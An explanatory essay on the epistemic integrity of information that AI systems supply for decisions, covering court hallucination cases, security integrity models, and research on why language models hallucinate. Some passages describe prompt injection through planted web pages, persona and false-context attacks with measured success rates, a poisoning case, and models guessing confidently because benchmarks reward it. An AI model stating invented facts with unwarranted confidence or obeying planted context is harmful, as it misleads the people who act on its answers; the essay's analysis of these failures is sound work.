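# The epistemic integrity of information that AI systems supply for decisions

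## What goes wrong when a decision rests on an AI's answer?

Information has epistemic integrity when it is supported, current, soundly reasoned, drawn from unmanipulated sources and stated with warranted confidence. The term has become useful because people and organisations now rely on AI systems' answers to decide many questions, from which supplier to trust to which argument to put before a court. In computer security, integrity means only that nobody has altered the data without authority, so a false statement can still have it.

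Some of the best-documented failures come from courts, because anyone can look up a cited decision by its volume and page. On 5 February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in the Southern District of New York, Judge Katherine Polk Failla gave judgment against Affable, one of the defendants, because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept filing AI-generated citations that he had not checked. In June 2025 Feldman had filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the suit against Affable. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist, and others did not contain the sentences he quoted from them. False or unsupported statements that an AI system presents as fact are usually called hallucinations.

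Feldman said he found his cases through Google, Google Scholar and vLex, a research service with AI features. He said he then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, running some of the arguments through vLex, checking citations with a tool named Paxton AI, and running the text through AI once more. He testified that he did not have time to go to a law library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the two standard legal databases, and he never fully checked the citations himself. Failla accepted that the false citations were hallucinations but found the rest of his account incoherent, including his suggestion that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Whether his account was true made no difference to his professional duty, because by that account he had still cited cases he had not read.

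Feldman then made two more filings, each with a false citation, and submitted the last while waiting for a hearing about the earlier two. Failla struck Affable's papers and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. The damages have not yet been set. In October, she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to another defendant's lawyer, who had discovered the false citations (National Law Review, 2026).

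This penalty was for repeated filings and is not typical for a single bad brief. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reviewed US rulings of this kind that involve a lawyer and state a sum of money, and found a median of $3,000. The case applies more generally in that the client, Affable, was penalized for a brief it had not written. Its remedy now is presumably to sue its own lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

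### How often it happens

Nobody knows how often parties rely on AI-hallucinated material in court. The count that journalists and some judges cite comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database built by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use remained an allegation. The database had 1,870 cases on 11 August 2026, according to a lawyer's column on Mondaq (2026), and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

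To turn this into a rate, one would need to know how many filings people prepare with AI, and no such figure exists. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a legal software company, divides an earlier count by the roughly 40 million cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023 and arrives at about 0.002 percent. As the guide warns, the count covers only errors that somebody caught. The denominator also includes every case in which nobody used AI. Both problems lower the figure, so 0.002 percent is at best a lower bound. A list of detected errors cannot establish that such cases are rare, though they may be. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many, all things considered, and Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also considers the possibility that they are a tiny fraction of litigation.

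The coverage is also uneven. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he told Robert that his coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The problem is the cases missing from the list. The entries it does include seem mostly sound, since a researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) had to remove only three of 117 as misclassified or duplicate.

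Nor does the count show whether AI systems are becoming more accurate. In June 2026 The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gave an eightfold rise over the past year, on Charlotin's data. By November Robert could report a fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He may be right, but several other things move the same number:

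- The number of users changes. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.
- Lawyers who have read about the sanctions may check more, which lowers the count even if the models stay exactly as they were.
- Rulings lag behind filings. Feldman's brief dates from June 2025 and the ruling on it from February 2026.
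- Cases enter the list late. Robert's quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet Social Science Space put the whole database at 719 in January. Even if that number was some weeks old, a good many older cases seem to have arrived afterwards, and the latest quarters will presumably fill up in the same way.

The database also often doesn't identify which model was at fault. Of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer, Vaquill found 466 that list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". To measure a trend in accuracy, someone would have to put the same questions to successive models and mark the answers.

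### What a language model does

The systems behind these filings are language models. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The surrounding software picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A 500-token answer takes 500 of these runs. The probability of a whole text is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it.

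The probabilities come from training. Developers show the model an enormous amount of text, the training data, and adjust its internal numbers (usually billions of them) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Further rounds of training then reward answers that people or automated tests rate well. The trained model consists of these numbers and contains no library of documents that it could consult. An invented citation can therefore look exactly like a genuine one. Citations always follow the same format, as Charlotin told the news agency AFP in an account carried by The Straits Times, so the pattern is easy to reproduce.

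An AI's answer depends on both its training and its context, which is everything the model reads when it answers: the question, any instructions from the company that runs the service, documents, and the conversation so far. Many systems also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database, fetches passages that seem relevant, and adds them to the context so that the model doesn't have to rely on its training alone. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, argues that retrieval can improve factual accuracy but that hallucinations persist because the model still generates its text by predicting likely words.

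In products that offer memory, the software usually saves notes from earlier sessions and later puts them back into the context, along with any mistakes they contain. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model can write a search query or a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model produces the next step. This may happen dozens of times before a person sees anything. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and any error in that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer.

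### From source to decision

In 2021 New York's highest court decided *Himmelstein*, a case about the state's law on deceptive business practices, published in the official reports at 37 N.Y.3d 169. The parties in *Flycatcher*, including Feldman, had cited it correctly several times. But Feldman's proposed reply brief cited it as "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC", a case that does not exist, with references to two volumes of federal decisions. One reference leads to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute over a rule about pet stores.

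The source was sound here, but a source can also be wrong from the start, out of date, or planted for an AI system to find. Court rulings are now creating a version of this problem. Judges who punish invented citations have to quote them, so a search for a fictitious case can turn up a genuine ruling that contains its name. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the notices that Lexis is attaching to such rulings, which warn of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

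Next, the right material has to reach the model's context. Retrieval may miss it, or return an old version or a different item with the same name. Feldman showed the court a search for "himmelstein consumer" in which the first result was the correct case and the third was a real but irrelevant credit-reporting case against a Comcast company. The ruling does not establish whether the correct *Himmelstein* opinion ever reached the tool that Feldman used. The context can also contain text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.

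A model can also reason badly from good material, drawing a conclusion the material does not support. The faulty citation seems to combine several real things, though that is a guess. It was also a poor inference on its face, which a reader could notice without a database. Failla observed that a federal case from the District of Columbia, offered on a point of New York law, should give any reasonable lawyer pause.

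An AI can also present sound material in a form that implies more than the material supports. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a correction from the New York Times, which had presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The summary may have been fair, but the quotation marks falsely indicated that he had said those words. An AI does the same kind of damage when it states an uncertain guess as settled fact.

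The person who decides comes last, and often there are several in a row. Feldman accepted the citation and filed it. Opposing counsel may or may not look up such a citation, and the judge may assume that one of the lawyers did. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk drafted a court order with an AI tool, and the judge issued it with a nonexistent precedent, invented passages of the statute and statements from people who did not exist. In October 2026 the appeals court removed the judge from the case.

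Some people try to close this last gap with more AI, and court records contain several examples of that failing. The Straits Times reports that a Louisiana lawyer, after a clerk caught fabricated quotations in his draft, asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, with seven false or misrepresented quotations. The Mondaq column describes a litigant without a lawyer who consulted four AI platforms and still submitted four fabricated citations. These cases show that running a brief through AI several times is no evidence that anyone has compared its citations with the sources. We cannot tell from them how often such checks work, because courts have no reason to write about a brief that a second tool successfully repaired.

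Often no one can tell afterwards which step introduced an error. Failla asked Feldman whether the false citations arose in the first draft, from a mismatch of names on Google Scholar, from a mistake in another court's opinion or from the automated citation check, and he could not give her a coherent answer. Each source of error needs a different remedy, so without a record of the steps it is hard to know what to fix.

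### What makes a decision context

A decision context, as used here, has three features: someone will act on the answer, an error has bad consequences, and the truth is often unknown at the time. Outside such a context, a false answer may matter very little, as when someone asks a chatbot about *Himmelstein* out of curiosity and gets the wrong volume number.

The first two also hold well outside the courts. Willison (2025) noted in October that the consulting firm Deloitte would refund part of the price of a $440,000 report to the Australian government, after the report was found to contain several errors and the firm admitted using generative AI to help write it. Governments commission reports to act on them, and acting on the errors could have done more harm than the loss of the money.

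The third feature is the awkward one, and the *Flycatcher* citations are unusually easy in this respect. A lawyer with the right database can check in a minute whether a precedent exists. But if an AI system had given a confident opinion on whether Affable should settle with Flycatcher early on, nobody could have looked up the answer on the day of the decision. Waiting for the outcome does not fully help, because it comes too late for whoever had to decide and is a poor measure of the information that went into the decision. Charlotin told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinated citations because they were right on the merits. Presumably others lose even though all their citations are correct.

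## How does this differ from confidentiality, integrity and availability?

Part of epistemic integrity is not new, since security engineers were using the word "integrity" decades before people turned to chatbots for information. But an AI's answer can be worthless even when the security property holds perfectly, and that property can fail without harming the answer.

### The three classical goals

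Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three classical goals of information security, known as the CIA triad. US federal law defines all three in section 3552 of Title 44. Confidentiality means preserving the authorised limits on who may see and disclose information. Availability means timely and reliable access to it. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", including ensuring authenticity (the information comes from its apparent source) and non-repudiation (the sender cannot later deny having sent it).

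The *integrity* page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary lists more than twenty definitions, many of them nearly identical. Most concern whether anyone has changed the data, but a few go further. An old Defense Department standard requires computerised data to match the source documents. Another definition, for positioning and navigation services such as GPS, defines integrity as how far users can trust the information to be correct, and includes timely warnings when they should not use it. A service that gives a wrong position without a warning fails to meet this definition even if nobody has tampered with it.

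Confidentiality and availability are easier to distinguish from epistemic integrity. A leak does not make a secret memo less accurate, and an AI service that is down gives no false answers. Both can still affect an answer indirectly. If a company's document store is offline and the AI answers from its training without mentioning this, the availability failure has caused an unsupported answer. A confidentiality rule that works as intended may also keep the decisive document out of the AI's context.

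### What the older models protect

Kenneth Biba's model of integrity comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Its starting point is the military rules for secrecy, which give every program and every file a security level. If sl stands for that level, s for a program and o for a file, the rules are:

- s may read o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s).
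- s may change o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o).

A program with secret clearance can therefore read a public file but not write to it, so secrets cannot leak downwards. Biba's best-known policy, strict integrity, assigns integrity levels (il) as well and turns both inequalities round:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

Untrustworthy material now cannot move up to a more trusted level. The payroll program cannot read a stranger's file, and the stranger's program cannot write to the payroll. Biba also proposed a milder "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, so after program s reads o, its level is min(il(s), il(o)). An AI agent under this policy could open any web page, but would then lose the right to change the company's accounts. That would limit the damage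 a hostile page could do, but would not make the agent's summary of the page any more accurate.

Biba assumes that someone has already established that a system works properly, and his rules are meant to stop anyone from corrupting it. They do not address whether a trusted file is true. In MITRE's definition, a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whatever the quality of that code. Biba does mention internal threats, which arise when a program is malicious or, "more likely, incorrect", but he leaves them to program verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. A hallucination probably fits best as an internal threat, but nobody has such a proof for a language model, and it is hard to see how one would write the specification.

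Ten years later David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney objected that security research had served the military's interest in secrecy and neglected what businesses need. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting in October 1987, lists the elements of their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. Under separation of duties, the employee who enters new stock may not also check stock out, because someone who did both could adjust the entries to hide a theft. A well-formed transaction is a change that staff can make only through an approved program, which keeps the records consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. The audit trail lets someone reconstruct each change.

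Clark and Wilson also consider whether data matches the world outside the computer. According to the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security*, a business mostly wants its records to give a true picture of reality, and it can test this by counting its stock and money and comparing them with the data. Of the classical models, Clark and Wilson's comes closest to epistemic integrity. But a business can't test an AI's recommendation of one supplier over another this way, because it can't count how reliable each supplier will be.

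In 1998 the security researcher Donn Parker extended the triad to a hexad by adding possession, utility and authenticity. A thief who steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN has taken possession of them even if he never opens it. Someone who encrypts a file and loses the key still has the data, intact and private, but it has no utility. Authenticity matters most here because Parker's definition includes conformity to fact. He defines integrity only as being whole and sound, and says explicitly that information can have it without being correct. US law treats authenticity as part of integrity and applies it to where information comes from. Two security policies can therefore use both terms but differ on which, if either, covers a false statement.

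### Intact data and bad information

The following cases compare integrity in the usual security sense with epistemic integrity.

| Case | Data integrity | Epistemic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| An untouched model invents a precedent | Holds, since nobody has altered the model or its data | Fails, because nothing supports the claim |
| A correctly signed price list has been superseded | Holds, since the signature matches the list as issued | Fails, because the list is not current |
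| A hostile web page arrives through a permitted search | Disputed, since nobody broke in or altered the page | Fails, because someone planted the source to steer the answer |
| An altered record happens to lead to a true answer | Fails | Fails, because the answer rests on a manipulated source |
| A clerk without editing rights corrects a wrong digit from the supplier's notice | Fails, because the clerk had no authority | Holds, if the rest of the answer is in order |

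A digital signature lets software confirm who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. It cannot reveal that the supplier sent out a new list yesterday. (Security engineers have a separate property, freshness, for some problems of this kind.)

Whether the hostile web page violates data integrity depends on what one is protecting. The page is exactly as its owner published it, and the search tool had permission to fetch it. Under Biba's strict policy, though, a trusted agent should never have read the page, and reading it is one way a prompt injection can enter.

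An altered record can leave an answer without epistemic integrity even when the answer is true. Suppose a fraudster raises a supplier's credit rating from B to A, and the supplier happens to have earned an A that same week. The AI correctly reports an A, but it would have reported an A even if the supplier still deserved a B. A buyer who relies on the report is right only by luck, like someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right minute. Data integrity and epistemic integrity both fail here, so the case does not show that the first can fail while the second survives. Showing that requires a case like that of the helpful clerk, who breaks the access rules and leaves the information better than it was.

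### Where to draw the line

The security researcher Bruce Schneier wants to define integrity broadly enough to cover most of what epistemic integrity means here. *The Age of Integrity*, on Schneier on Security, describes a narrow sense, in which nobody tampers with data in transit or storage, and a broad sense, in which data is correct and accurate from collection to deletion. The broad sense also covers honest mistakes. Schneier argues by analogy with privacy that if exposing personal data on a website is a breach even when nobody looks at it, then failing to guarantee the accuracy of data is a breach even when nobody manipulates it.

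The analogy is limited because a well-run website can avoid exposing its users' data, but no language model can guarantee that its output is accurate. Taken literally, the principle would put every chatbot in permanent breach, and calling one "in breach" would not help anyone decide which answers to rely on.

A longer essay, Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, divides the broad sense into input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. Several of its examples involve no attacker. In 1999 NASA lost the $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. The essay classes this as a processing failure, and an invented precedent would presumably be one too. But its examples of integrity failures also include a 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations, which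 looks like a failure of confidentiality, and an image generator that showed white men as CEOs whatever the user asked for. The definition seems wide enough to cover almost any malfunction.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, keep the triad but put incorrect and unreliable responses under integrity, next to tampered ones. They distinguish failures that occur without an attacker from those an attacker causes, using two tests, or "games", borrowed from cryptography. The completeness game tests whether the system behaves as it should when nobody interferes. The security game tests whether an adversary with stated powers, such as choosing part of the training data or of the context, can make the system misbehave. On this account, the untouched model that invents a precedent has an integrity problem, but one of safety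 rather than security.

Both games need a verdict on each result, which Villa and colleagues represent by a predicate φ that is true if the result is helpful and harmless. They concede that no algorithm can define correctness for a general-purpose system, and that φ depends on the designer's objectives. A model trained to say that elephants can fly therefore meets its developer's objectives when it says so. Biba's code of behaviour has the same gap. A system could then be formally proved to have integrity while faithfully giving out false information. The standard for epistemic integrity has to come from the evidence rather than from what the provider wants.

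*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on attackers who build hidden behaviour into a model, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise how a system behaves. This definition is close to tampering and excludes hallucinations that nobody planned. That makes the term usable, because there is always a culprit to look for and usually a point of entry to defend. The boundary is still unclear, though. In one of the report's examples, a researcher put malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on it. Nobody broke in, because DeepSeek collected the text itself. "Unauthorised" must therefore cover material that a developer takes in without knowing what it is.

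Ghafouri and colleagues use the term "epistemic integrity" more narrowly in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), to mean the match between how certain a model's wording sounds and how certain the model is. This match is only one of the things a decision-maker needs.

### Adding trust and autonomy

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) keeps the three goals and adds trust and autonomy. Trust means justified confidence in an AI's claims when someone may be trying to manipulate the AI. Autonomy means that the people who use the AI keep their own judgement. To protect trust, Aydin recommends recording where each claim came from, reporting uncertainty accurately and checking claims against independent sources.

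The proposal comes with experiments. Aydin ran 12,180 trials on seven AI systems to test seven weaknesses, among them inventing references, adopting false claims from the context and giving in to emotional framing. Each system answered under normal conditions, under attack, and under attack with a defence, which drew on a protocol that Aydin calls "Think First, Verify Always". The effect of a defence is

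η = 1 − (success rate of the attack with the defence) / (success rate without it).

A value of 1 means the defence stopped every attack, 0 means it changed nothing, and a negative value means it made attacks more effective.

The clearest backfire came from instructing systems to verify when the context contained false claims. Without a defence, the attack's median success rate across systems was 56%. With the instruction, the median η was −0.32, meaning that the typical system made about a third more errors. The worst η was −1.35, or 2.35 times as many errors, and the best was about 0, so by Aydin's measure the instruction helped none of the systems. Aydin advises protecting the stored knowledge and the retrieval step instead of relying on such prompts. It is unclear why they backfired. One guess is that the systems had nothing to verify against, because the trials did not include retrieval,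 and the instruction merely drew attention to the planted claim.

Aydin's summary presents a range from a 96% reduction to a 135% increase as the effect of identical defences on different systems, but the two ends come from different attacks. The 96% reduction is the best result against emotional framing, where the median was only 0.02, and the 135% increase is the worst result against false claims in the context. The figures show that a defence can do harm, but not that the same instruction protects one system from planted claims while exposing another to them.

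The test of invented references is closer to the problem in the courts. Aydin pressed the systems to cite sources and checked the DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) they produced. The median share of invalid DOIs was 93%, and the defence made no difference. Instructions to keep to a role worked much better against attempts to give the system a different persona, with a median η of 1.

The evidence on autonomy is an experiment with 151 people, in which a three-minute lesson improved their security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points overall. That is a useful result for such a short lesson, but it does not show that the benefit would last a month or that autonomy belongs among the goals of security.

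All of this comes from a preprint by Aydin, a single independent researcher, and rests on two of Aydin's own studies. Aydin also notes that seven systems cannot represent all designs, that the sessions lasted minutes to hours, and that a test of DOIs misses subtler fabrications. The risk scores deserve less weight than the raw rates because Aydin rescales the scores so that the lowest of the seven weaknesses gets 0 and the highest gets 10. Persona attacks therefore get an inherent risk of 0, although their median success rate was 22%.

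Of the two additions, trust overlaps with much of epistemic integrity, but Aydin defines it in terms of manipulation, and that definition doesn't fit well when a model invents a precedent without anyone having tampered with it. Autonomy is a property of the person deciding rather than of the information, so someone can think entirely independently and still receive an outdated price list.

### Security or just quality?

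A security engineer might object that the wider senses of integrity merely rename the old problem of information quality, and that calling poor quality a failure of integrity could lead organisations to treat accidents and attacks alike. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why treating them alike would be a mistake. Safety work deals largely with accidents, whose frequency people can estimate from past data. Security work has to plan for the worst case, because it assumes an adversary who looks for the weakest point. In the paper's example, an attacker can trigger at will a failure that would occur by accident once in a million times.

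Suppose a purchasing department receives 10,000 invoices a month and uses an AI that misreads one in a million. An accidental misreading will happen about once in eight years, which is little cause for concern. But if a dishonest supplier finds out which layout causes the misreading, it can use that layout on every invoice it sends. The error rate in ordinary use is then almost no guide to the department's risk.

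SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports a reply that Schneier gave at a security conference in March 2026. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. He said this was an integrity failure even though there was no malicious actor, and he thinks integrity failures that cause widespread harm are security failures too. This does not really answer the objection, because the amount of harm shows how much a failure matters, while the engineer's point was that accidents and attacks call for different methods.

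A better reply starts with the person who has to decide. A buyer who overpays because a price list is old loses the same money as one who overpays because somebody altered it, and neither can tell at the time which has happened. Both need to know whether the answer is fit to act on, so for them the two questions belong together. The Defense Department's security definition of integrity already covers accidental as well as malicious alteration, and the definition used in navigation is about correctness itself. But the objection is right that whoever has to repair the fault, or estimate how often it will recur, must know whether there was an attacker. This is a good reason not to broaden the security term any further, and to use a separate term that includes manipulation as a distinct category.

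### A working definition

An answer has epistemic integrity for a given decision if it meets five conditions:

1. **It is supported.** Evidence outside the answer bears out each claim the decision depends on, and someone could find that evidence.
2. **It is current.** Nothing relevant has overtaken the evidence by the time of the decision.
3. **Its sources are unmanipulated.** Nobody has altered or planted them in order to steer the answer.
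4. **It is soundly reasoned.** The conclusion follows from the evidence, or the evidence makes it as likely as the answer claims.
5. **It states its confidence as the evidence warrants.** A guess reads as a guess, and a gap in the evidence is visible to the reader.

The confidentiality, integrity and availability triad directly addresses only the third condition, and only partly, because a planted web page can pass every access check. Each condition can also be met to different degrees, and choosing a restaurant requires less support than choosing a surgeon.

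Truth is not one of the five conditions. An AI's opinion on whether Affable should settle with Flycatcher could meet all five and still be wrong, because good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion. But Affable could have looked into each of the five on the day it had to decide.

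## Why do AI systems state false things plausibly?

A language model learns to write by predicting text, and a false sentence can fit the patterns in that text as well as a true one. The false sentence "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June" has correct grammar, a real name and a date where a date belongs. In May 2025, Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

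The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that treats hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The work claims that pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, leads a model to produce some false statements even if that text contains none. It also claims that the tests developers then use to compare their models reward guessing.

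### From judging to writing

The proof of the first claim begins with judging whether a finished statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that judges validity badly must also produce false statements when it writes.

All plausible texts fall into either a set V of valid texts or a set E of errors, and we assume that the training data comes only from V. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E, which is the chance that a text it generates is false.

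Now toss a coin. On heads, draw a valid text, with the frequencies of the training data. On tails, draw one of the errors at random, each with the same chance. The model's own probabilities act as the judge: the verdict is "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

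The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. It is a weak measure of calibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a verdict can be wrong. First, a false text may pass, which means the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. The coin-toss test contains that text with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate in generating text as to the error rate in judging it. Second, a true text may fail because the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the model's total probability below the threshold is still about right, so the probability missing from true texts must have gone to false ones.

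If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, the model gives each of the 365 possible dates, one true and 364 false, a probability of 1/365 (leaving aside leap years and "I don't know"). That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes err_iiv one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is slightly higher.

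Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model can learn to tell "greetings" from "greatings", so the bound for such errors is close to zero. Current models rarely misspell anything.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, estimates how many facts are like the missing birthday, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the log. The chance that the next bird is of a new species is then roughly 20%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* applies the same estimate to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one fresh from pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

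The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others never appear in it, even though the model may correctly reproduce every fact that appears once.

The newer work extends the result to models that answer questions, and to training data in which some of the answers are "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

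where N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The correction terms are large for small collections. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, a billion examples give a bound of about 19%, but a million give only about 8%.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, and the questions people ask resemble those in it.
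- Each question has one correct answer, with one way to write it.
- The answers are random and independent, so nobody could work out one from another.
- The model is calibrated, so δ is small.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors in practice where the first two fail. Where the third fails, there could be fewer errors, because many real facts are partly predictable from others, as a person's approximate age is from the year they left school. The fourth matters most. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions. But developers train models further after pretraining, and they don't have to keep δ small when they do.

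Facts that appear only once in the training data are a weaker explanation than one might expect for the invented precedents that courts keep finding. Publications are usually mentioned many times, in catalogues, on web pages and in other works' references, so few of them should appear only once, yet models have often invented nonexistent ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a different cause, that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. I would guess the same is true of reported court decisions, at least the well-known ones.

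A poor fit between model and task also explains errors in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Models receive text as tokens such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

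### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

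Tests of two OpenAI models show that this kind of score hides information. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first ran it unchanged, then added an instruction saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should always make its best guess.

| Model and condition | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
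| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess instead of abstaining, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

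### When a model should abstain

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 at this point, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

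p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. An answer that is 90% likely to be correct is worth 0.6 points on average, so the model should give it. One that is 60% likely to be correct is worth −0.6, so the model should abstain, although under ordinary grading the same answer would have earned 0.6. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, which might suit a question about the load limit of a lift better than one about an obscure acronym.

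Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the software replaced them with "I don't know". Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

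Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in almost every case, but not nearly enough.

The experiment supports the narrower half of the argument, that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a safeguard that cuts errors. It does not show that such scores caused the guessing in the first place, which would require training similar models under different grading rules. Three of the four authors are or were OpenAI employees, and a sceptic could add that developers choose which scores to pursue. Still, the arithmetic is correct regardless of who does it, and changing a grading rule is easy.

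### Is hallucination inevitable?

The lower bound applies to calibrated base models, so it does not imply that every AI system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that answers questions from a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem implies that this program can't be calibrated in the sense of δ, but that gives users no reason to object to it.

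*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a proof of a stronger claim, that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model, whatever its design, training data or prompt. The proof uses diagonalisation, a standard technique in the theory of computation. Roughly, one lists every computable model, assigns each its own question, and defines the correct answer to that question as something other than what the model outputs. Every computable model is therefore wrong on at least one question.

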